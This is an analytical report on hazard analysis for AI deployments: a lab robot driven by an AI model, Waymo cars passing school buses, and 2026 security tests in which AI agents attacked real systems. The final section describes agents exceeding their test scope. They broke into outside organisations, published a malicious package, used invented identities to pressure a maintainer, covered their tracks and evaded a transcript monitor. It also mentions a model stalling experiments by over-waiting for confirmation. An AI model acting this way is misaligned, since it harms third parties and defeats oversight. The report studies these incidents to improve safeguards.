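The arm could restart without any equipment fault. The technician sees a crooked plate, pauses the run on the screen and reaches in. The model finds a paused run with no error message, treats the deck as clear, and resumes the run to finish by morning. Agilent's *BenchCel Microplate Handler User Guide* recommends having a main emergency stop for the plate-handling robot and every other device on its safety circuit, and teaching all operators how to use it. The advice is sound, but someone straightening a plate may not think of the task as an emergency, so the laboratory also needs a rule for routine access.

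noze's *Model Hardware Standard* reports that at the biotechnology company Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude responded to a bubble error by trying again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Claude had not worked out the cause from the error. After the staff explained it and told Claude to use a clean well and mix less, Claude did so for the rest of the run.

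The hazard of sample left in the tips comes partly from the normal recovery procedure. Hamilton's *My Run Stopped Early (power outage, collision, abort) on My Microlab Prep*, written for another liquid handler, tells users to check that the pipetting tools can move upwards freely and then eject the tips as soon as possible, because tips wear out the seals. Any liquid in the tips is lost with them, which in most laboratories would waste a little reagent but here could use up the last of a patient's tumour cells.

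From these scenarios the laboratory could write three steps:

1. Before reaching into the robot, the technician locks out remote commands with the key on the robot and keeps the key. She unlocks it only after she has closed the shield and checked the plates.
2. After the first bubble error on a patient's sample, the model stops and messages the technician. She looks at the well and decides whether to continue in a clean one.
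3. If a run ends with a patient's sample in the tips, the technician puts a clean, labelled plate under them before she ejects anything. If the tools cannot move freely, she calls the scientist first.

The technician may never skip the lockout, because she would gain very little and could lose a finger. The bubble rule moves a decision from the model to the person who can see the well. The laboratory would have to check that its robot has such a lock, and rehearse the recovery step with water. It should also repeat the analysis when it changes the model or the equipment, or when the technician will no longer be there at night.

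### Keeping operating limits with the device

Some limits are the same in every laboratory. The safe speed of a heavy robotic arm depends mostly on the arm, but a model may be unable to find that speed if it is only in a paper manual or one engineer's memory. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which the company opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, stores this information with the device.

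Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "read temperature" and "set temperature" into the device's own commands. Users add a description of the device to the driver in ordinary words, or let an AI agent interview them about it. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic designed the standard to work with other companies' models too. A manufacturer could, for example, limit the speeds and angles at which any model may move a robotic arm.

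There is good reason to enforce such limits outside the model. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when given the situations as text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home. But the results suggest that laboratories can't rely on a good result in a text test to predict what a model will do with a robotic arm. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi et al., 2026) likewise found that models' safety performance in laboratory scenarios was on average 32% lower than their scores on general multiple-choice questions.

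The main safety evidence for the standard comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, and deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. As noze observes, this is the right kind of test but a small sample. The researchers had also anticipated all six faults, and they did not test hazards such as a hand in the robot or a bubble in a well.

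At QuEra, a quantum computing company, Claude rewrote a script that restores a laser to its exact frequency. The company's earlier script had worked 58% of the time. The new one succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, with no model involved while it ran. Running without a model is faster, and it is also safer because engineers can inspect a fixed script before they use it. During development, Claude often waited for a person to confirm steps that it considered slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle overnight. The QuEra team preferred this to an agent with too little caution, but in a laboratory that works with living cells, the cells might die during such a delay.

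Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and that the standard does not yet work with devices that lack a programming interface. The company had not published the specification by the end of August, so outsiders could not check how the drivers enforce their limits. Whoever writes the file may also face legal consequences. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* points out that a file limiting an arm's movements might count as a safety component under new EU machinery rules, which apply from 20 January 2027.

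In the tumour laboratory, a driver could enforce the lockout if the robot reports the position of its key. The laboratory could also write the bubble rule into the device's description, though the model might have to recognise a bubble error to follow it. Somebody in the laboratory has to add that this plate holds the last of a patient's cells, because the robot's manufacturer could not know that. A limit on each device also does not ensure that two devices work together safely. For example, the arm may move at a permitted speed and still hit the tips if it arrives too early.

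### Time, judgement and open-ended use

A fair objection to hazard analysis is that it is slow. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their version takes time and expertise. This may matter more as other work gets faster. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote its drivers and the software to coordinate them in about eight hours, where a supplier would usually have needed several weeks. A few days of analysis would hardly have delayed a project that took weeks, but it would now take longer than connecting the machines, and a busy laboratory will be tempted to skip it.

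Language models can help with this analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft possible loss scenarios and another to group them, but warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools of this kind and found hazards in the tools. For example, a tool might email its report with errors still unresolved, or someone might tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. A person still has to check the result, which uses up some of the time saved. A small laboratory might do better to analyse only the few actions that could injure someone or destroy a sample.

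The result also depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, whose purpose is to put judgements in writing so that others can challenge them. That defence is reasonable, but it works only if people who know how the work is done read the analysis. An analyst who interviewed only the scientist might not learn that the technician reaches in to straighten plates. Rismani and colleagues add that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design, so a deployer should at least have the front-line operators read the diagram and say what is missing.

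The hardest objection is that nobody can list every condition in which people might use a general-purpose model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* states that testers of cars cannot list every driving situation either, but should cover the essential ones within the stated domain. A deployer can likewise make its task much smaller by considering only its own setting. The tumour laboratory needs to know what happens when its model sends one of a limited number of commands to a particular robot, not how the model writes poetry or gives legal advice.

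This works as long as the commands stay limited. The Model Hardware Standard also lets an agent write code that combines commands from several devices, so a model could create a procedure that nobody has analysed. The laboratory can restore the boundary by having the scientist approve each new script before it runs, though this slows the work somewhat. A public chatbot has no comparable boundary, since anyone can ask it about anything. A description of its operating conditions would be too broad to help an assessor find specific hazards, so its developer has to rely much more on general rules and the model's judgement.

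## Waymo robotaxis and school buses in Austin

A robotaxi deployment has a much clearer boundary than a public chatbot deployment. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sets its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. It writes the driving software and owns the cars, so it is both developer and deployer. Yet during the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, on ordinary streets where the company meant them to drive.

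When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped, because a child may step out from in front of the bus.

### How a rule about not blocking buses became a hazard

Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to the notice, Waymo's software has features that keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights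 flashing or its stop arm out.

Neither the rule against blocking buses nor the attempt to improve predictions looks dangerous by itself. The rule had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, and every self-driving company tries to improve its predictions. In terms of the hazard analysis described above, the car took an action when it was dangerous to do so because its process model was wrong, without any sensor or brake needing to fail.

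The mechanism probably doesn't account for every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in that city since May, so at least one came before the August release. In Austin, the school district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but most cars did not have the new software until a month later. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in such events, which suggests some had happened already.

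### From the first known event to the recall

The first incident that Waymo later traced to the fault occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation.

A more alarming event happened in Atlanta on the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to the children getting off. A local television station broadcast video of it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

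Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and wrote a correction. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to install the correction without waiting for the next regular release, and began to study how dangerous the behaviour was. Waymo updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall notice on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles and linked 12 police citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November.

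Every car had received the new software more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall. The filing put the fault and its correction on the public record but did not change how any car drove.

Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to the last update, which is quick for a car manufacturer, and it found the first event without outside help. But its safety committee knew about the fault for the last 18 days of this period, and the filing lists no limits on where or when the uncorrected cars could drive.

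### What the school district saw and asked for

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which runs the city's public schools, had some of the best evidence about the hazard, although it was not the system's developer, deployer or front-line operator. Its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out, and it knows where and when every bus stops.

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates meant to solve the problem. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied with a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo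 stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it made deeper changes to the software and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

The district concluded prematurely from the five new violations that the update did not work. The latest violation it had recorded by then was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The district could hardly have known this if it understood Waymo's letter to mean that the update was already in place.

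Better evidence came on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while students were boarding, even though every car had the correction by then. According to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, had meanwhile taken up the district's request. On 24 November, Topka, the director of its defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving in those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed the recall but kept driving. "They did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," Sneed said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*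 (2025).

The district had little power to compel Waymo. Texas law largely prevents cities from regulating self-driving vehicles, according to Hoodline's *Robotaxis stall in Austin floodwaters as cops, feds and lawmakers pile on* (2026). The district could report violations to the police, who issued citations. Each citation cost Waymo $300, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), a trivial sum for a company with 3,000 cars.

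NHTSA could at least demand information, and on 3 December 2025 it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. It asked whether Waymo's approach to school buses differed from place to place, and if so why. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, how Waymo decides to restrict its operations or ground its fleet, and on what basis a remote assistant may let a car pass a bus. Within six weeks, an incident in Austin suggested that NHTSA had been right to ask about remote assistants.

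### A wrong answer from Michigan

When Waymo's software is unsure about a situation, the car can contact a remote assistant, a person in a distant office who gives it information or advice. Waymo says these workers do not steer or drive the cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About 70 are on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though the whole fleet is not on the road at once.

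The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), draws on video to describe an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road was undivided and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

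The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus while the car waited for an answer. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, followed by the vehicle behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans, and nobody was hurt.

The failure on 12 January was different from the one in the recall. In the autumn, cars drove on because their software wrongly calculated that they were in the way. On 12 January, the car remained stopped while others passed and requested help, then drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. It would have done so even if Waymo's correction to the rule about priority vehicles had worked perfectly.

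The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". The traffic may have misled the assistant, since four drivers had already passed the bus as if it were not loading. The assistant was also more than a thousand miles away, in Michigan. A crossing guard on East Oltorf Street could easily have answered the question, and a remote assistant with a list of the district's bus stops and times could have seen that a school bus standing there just before eight on a Monday was almost certainly picking up children.

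If the assistant wrongly answers "Yes", an empty car waits for a minute or so, whereas a wrong "No" lets the car drive past children. Waymo could therefore reasonably demand more evidence for a "No", for example by having another assistant confirm it or by keeping the car still until the bus moves off. Confirmation would take up more of the assistants' time, and waiting would sometimes hold up traffic.

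Seven operators of self-driving vehicles, responding to questions from Senator Ed Markey, all claimed a further safeguard: their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. Senator Markey's office (2026) says the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. The doubt seems justified, and the problem isn't limited to Waymo. A car can reject bad advice only if its software recognises the danger, but it requests advice mostly when its software does not recognise what is in front of it. In its full report, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that cars with nobody at the wheel need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup. The car on East Oltorf Street had no human backup who could overrule the answer from Michigan.

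### The federal investigations since then

The NTSB's investigation also covers an incident two days later, which involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. The board later added another incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). It has not yet named a probable cause for any of the incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

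On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA now wants to establish whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet found that Waymo did anything wrong.

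NHTSA referred to "a large number of reported incidents" but has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin and Atlanta had together recorded 25 incidents by mid-November 2025. As a rough lower limit, more than 25 must have followed if NHTSA counted all of these. Press reports and the NTSB describe only a handful of the later incidents.

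Part of that number may be due to more driving. Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week in October 2025 and over four million by February 2026, so the same rate of incidents per mile would have produced about twice as many each week. Some of the later incidents may also have had causes that the correction was not meant to address, as on 12 January. But if the fault described in the recall was the main cause of the incidents, a correction that removed most of the hazard should have reduced their number despite the extra miles.

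### Waymo's defence

Waymo says none of these events led to a collision. In the recall notice, it added that the sensors and software that detect and avoid pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. A car that illegally passes a school bus may still brake for a child, and probably faster than a distracted driver would.

Waymo also claims to be safer than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November update had made its cars better than people at handling school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). He also said that Waymo has twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries in the cities where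 it operates, and mentions two independent analyses that support its safety claim. When the NTSB began its investigation in January, Peña again said he was confident that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

Waymo replied to the recall query in November 2026 that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes this statement. Ecoloauto adds that Waymo promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

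The general crash figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but weak evidence about their safety around school buses. Cars rarely meet a loading bus, so a serious fault there would barely change the average. Comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped buses would be more useful. Education Week (2026) notes that human drivers pass the bus alongside the automated cars in some of the districts' own videos, and the five on East Oltorf Street suggest that the human standard is low. But the recall notice gives no rate for either, and calculating one requires the number of times a car met a stopped bus, which is among the data NHTSA requested.

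Waymo also has the advantage that correcting its software improves the whole fleet within two weeks, whereas a police fine for one impatient driver doesn't change how the others on that street drive. But the fleet can get worse just as quickly, as it did in September 2025.

The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but it is an imperfect measure. The period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera on the bus, someone to review the video and a police force that acts on it. Education Week reported that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, which could mean either that Waymo's cars performed better there or that nobody was recording them. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's finding could both be true if most of the later incidents took place between December and March.

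A Waymo car also hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car at drop-off time and had minor injuries. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, according to the NTSB. No school bus was involved, and NHTSA (2026) is investigating the collision separately.

### What restricted hours would have cost and prevented

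The district proposed a simple deployment-specific procedure that would have kept driverless cars off Austin's roads while school buses were running. Waymo would have had to stop operating for eight hours and ten minutes of every school day, including both rush hours.

The restriction would probably have prevented nearly all of the later incidents in Austin, since the district chose the hours to cover the times when children get on and off buses. The 12 January incident happened well within those hours. The district's count rose from 19 in November to about two dozen in January, so the restriction might have prevented around five incidents in those two months and at least one more in March. It would also have worked without anyone understanding the cause. The software correction could help only with the fault that Waymo had diagnosed, but keeping the cars parked would have prevented them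 from passing school buses whether the fault lay with the software or with an assistant in Michigan.

Besides losing Waymo fares, a ban for a third of the day would have put many of its passengers in cars driven by people, because they would still have had to get to work. If Waymo's crash figures are right, some of those journeys would have been more dangerous, including for children on foot. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect for Austin. Since none of the bus incidents injured anyone, Waymo could argue that such a ban might do more harm than it prevents. The argument has some force, but it depends on how likely a car passing a bus is to hit a child, and a few dozen incidents without a collision cannot show that this risk is negligible.

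The district also made lifting the restriction conditional on a guarantee that Waymo's cars would always obey the law. No company can guarantee that, so the restriction might have lasted indefinitely. A measurable condition would have been easier to accept, such as a set number of recorded encounters with stopped buses without a violation.

Waymo has used such restrictions more readily elsewhere. When an empty car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, the company responded the same day by excluding times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

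| Fault | Vehicles recalled | What Waymo did before it had a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a stopped school bus too early | 3,067 | Kept driving during school hours |
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Excluded risky times and places the same day |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving |

When the district wrote on 20 November, Waymo had a good reason to treat school buses differently from floods and construction zones. It had no final correction for those, but it had finished installing one for school buses three days earlier and believed that it worked. This reason was weaker after the video of 1 December, and it did not apply between 30 October and 17 November, when Waymo knew about the fault and many cars still had it. A restriction for those two and a half weeks would have been less of a burden than an open-ended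 one, and would probably have prevented the five violations that turned the district against the company.

Waymo and the district could also have agreed on a narrower procedure, in which the district sent Waymo its list of stops and times and Waymo routed cars away from those streets for a few minutes around each stop. A car that still met a bus could have waited until the bus drove off, regardless of what a remote assistant advised. The detours would make trips slightly longer, and a waiting car would occasionally block a bus that needed room to turn, which Waymo's original rule was meant to avoid. Somebody would also have to update the list whenever the district changed a route. A car with an outdated list could be less safe than one with no list if it treated an unlisted bus as parked.

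Part of the hazard was national, because school buses all over the United States have stop arms. Waymo was therefore right to correct the rule about priority vehicles for its whole fleet, and its engineers could have tested the August release against stopped buses without knowing anything about Austin. Only Austin could supply the timetable, the video and an early warning that the correction had not ended the problem.

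### The San Francisco power failure

The danger in Austin came from Waymo's cars moving, but a few weeks after the recall decision, its cars in San Francisco caused trouble by staying still. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) describes how a fire cut power to part of the city in December 2025, and Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. They blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

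Stopping when traffic lights are out is a sensible precaution for one car, but dozens of cars stopping in the same district can block roads that fire engines need. Remote assistance does not scale easily to such an event. With around 70 assistants on duty for all of Waymo's cities, even briefly helping each stalled car could create a queue, and the waiting cars would block the street.

A rule to keep moving at traffic lights that have lost power would have helped in San Francisco, but a general preference for moving over waiting caused the failures beside the school buses. Waymo therefore needs different rules for the two situations, and for a power failure it also needs arrangements with the city. Austin officials have begun to ask for these. According to Hoodline, they want operators of self-driving cars to keep their vehicles away from major incidents, share their disaster plans and take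 part in emergency drills. In a drill, the city and the operators could settle in advance who moves a stalled car and how a fire crew contacts that person.

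## Security tests in which AI agents reached real systems

A test environment where developers use a model before release is also a deployment setting. It has its own machines, network connections, written instructions and staff, and a mistake involving any of these can harm people outside it. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools, mostly without supervision) attacked real organisations during security tests at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

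Security tests measure how much a model could help a hacker. In a common type, the capture-the-flag exercise, the testers invent a company, build a simulated network for it and hide secret information there. The agent has to break in and find it. To measure what the model itself can do, the testers switch off the filters that stop the public version from helping with attacks. The agent is therefore told to attack and has fewer safeguards than the public version, so safety depends mostly on the test environment.

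### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents.

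In all three cases, Claude worked in an environment from Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for Anthropic. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company knew.

Each incident involved a different version of Claude. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the invented target and took data about its users. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised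 the name of a real company. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. During the rest of the run, it tried to end the task seven more times, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

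The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and no one intervened in any of them. The Mythos 5 run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. Opus 4.6 reached its text limit, and Opus 4.7 lost access to the company's system. Only the research model ended its own run.

Seven runs out of more than 141,000 is a tiny share, but most of the runs probably never combined an open connection with a task the agent had no way to finish. The share is therefore of little use for predicting how an agent behaves when both conditions hold.

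### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI found its incident much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour and then reviewed the whole evaluation, which consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the intended scope across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

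In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, a real person, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used those messages.

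AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. Outsiders provided an important check, as they did in Austin, where the school district's cameras recorded the Waymo cars.

### An unnoticed connection and a missing prohibition

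AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's instructions included no ban on using it against outsiders or on deceiving people.

| | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Claimed there was no access; set no limits on where to search | Did not prohibit attacks or deception online |
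| Problems with the task | Some targets became unreachable during the run | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Monitoring | Mostly a sample of transcripts, afterwards | General security monitoring, not designed for the test |
| Discovery | Up to seven months later | Within about three days |

In terms of the hazard analysis described earlier, Anthropic gave its agent a wrong process model. An agent that accepts "you have no internet access" has to treat every website it reaches as part of the simulation. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a truthful prompt might have led Claude to treat the real systems differently.

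AISI's agents had no such false statement to rely on, but they also had no rule against attacking third parties. AISI explains that with earlier models, it had not been clear that a model with safety training needed such a rule. It had therefore relied on the developers' general training, which was enough in 112 of the 122 runs.

A check that the network was sealed would have caught Anthropic's mistake but not AISI's, because AISI's network was working as its staff intended.

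### The rules written afterwards

The rules Anthropic drew up for outside testers at the end of August also apply to its own tests. They add several layers of defence, because Anthropic had been relying largely on one, the configuration of the environment.

By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the evaluator must confirm this before every evaluation. Testers run these exercises thousands of times, so an agent has many chances to find a connection that someone left open. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model try to escape the environment first, under close human supervision and without internet access, and to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

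Even careful testers can miss an error, so the other rules have to work when this one fails. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a newer AISI test network whose security design Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, though this error was inside the simulated network.

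**Testers should confirm that the task can be solved.** An agent given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it, including some outside the scope of the exercise. AISI adopted a similar check, although some of its agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed for the intended solution.

Checking a target before a test starts doesn't prevent it from failing later. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with one change to the instructions, which let the model end the task without penalty if the environment failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The August rules don't include a requirement to provide such an exit, but evaluators have good reason to add one given this result, and to test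 that it works given the January incident.

Every prompt should state the scope of the test as an instruction, listing the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures a machine, the second sentence becomes false and gives the agent a reason to misread whatever it finds. The instruction not to access the internet still applies when the configuration is wrong, which is when it matters most.

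Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 support this rule. The researchers replayed the model's attack on the real company from different points and varied what the model saw. When they changed nothing, it continued to act against the company's site in about 69% of replays. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the people running the test reduced it to zero.

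However, a prohibition may lose its effect during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The incident ran to almost 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning might have had little influence by the end. But the replays started when the model was already pursuing its plan, and a clear limit at the outset might have kept it from forming that plan. An evaluator can easily state the scope at the start and repeat it during the run.

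**Evaluators should decide in advance what stops a run.** They should give the scope of the exercise to a monitor, which may be another model or a set of fixed rules. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. A review of the transcripts the next week would have been too late for the 15 systems that installed the package within an hour.

Under the August rules, the monitor should watch the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic's later tests suggest that evaluators should combine the two carefully. One of the company's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the systems as simulated and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But in the research model's run, the same monitor raised an alarm only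 because the model wrote about the harm it had done. A monitor that first judges the actions separately and then checks the reasoning for admissions would probably have caught both. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

AISI has made similar changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation and limit in advance what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions. By 1 October, AISI had put its promised controls in place and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

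The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA gave similar advice that month in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include telling agents their scope and expecting that agents will exploit misconfigurations. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the security executive Parnes (2026) objects that the advice leaves victims exposed, though one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

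A sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker, who has internet access. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Small organisations may find this hard to afford. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would make smaller teams less able to find dangerous failures, and suggests shared test facilities and common reporting templates.

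### Whether the set-up or the model was at fault

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model during a test). Anthropic had told Claude to capture the flag and that there was no internet access, and Claude's conclusion was arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, a research model, had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

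By the end of August, the company described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour. In September, it called the behaviour misaligned and withdrew part of its first account, writing that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. In its new assessment, the company identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to others to finish a task.

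The best evidence for biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, and the false statement in its instructions does not fully explain why it rarely did so during the incident.

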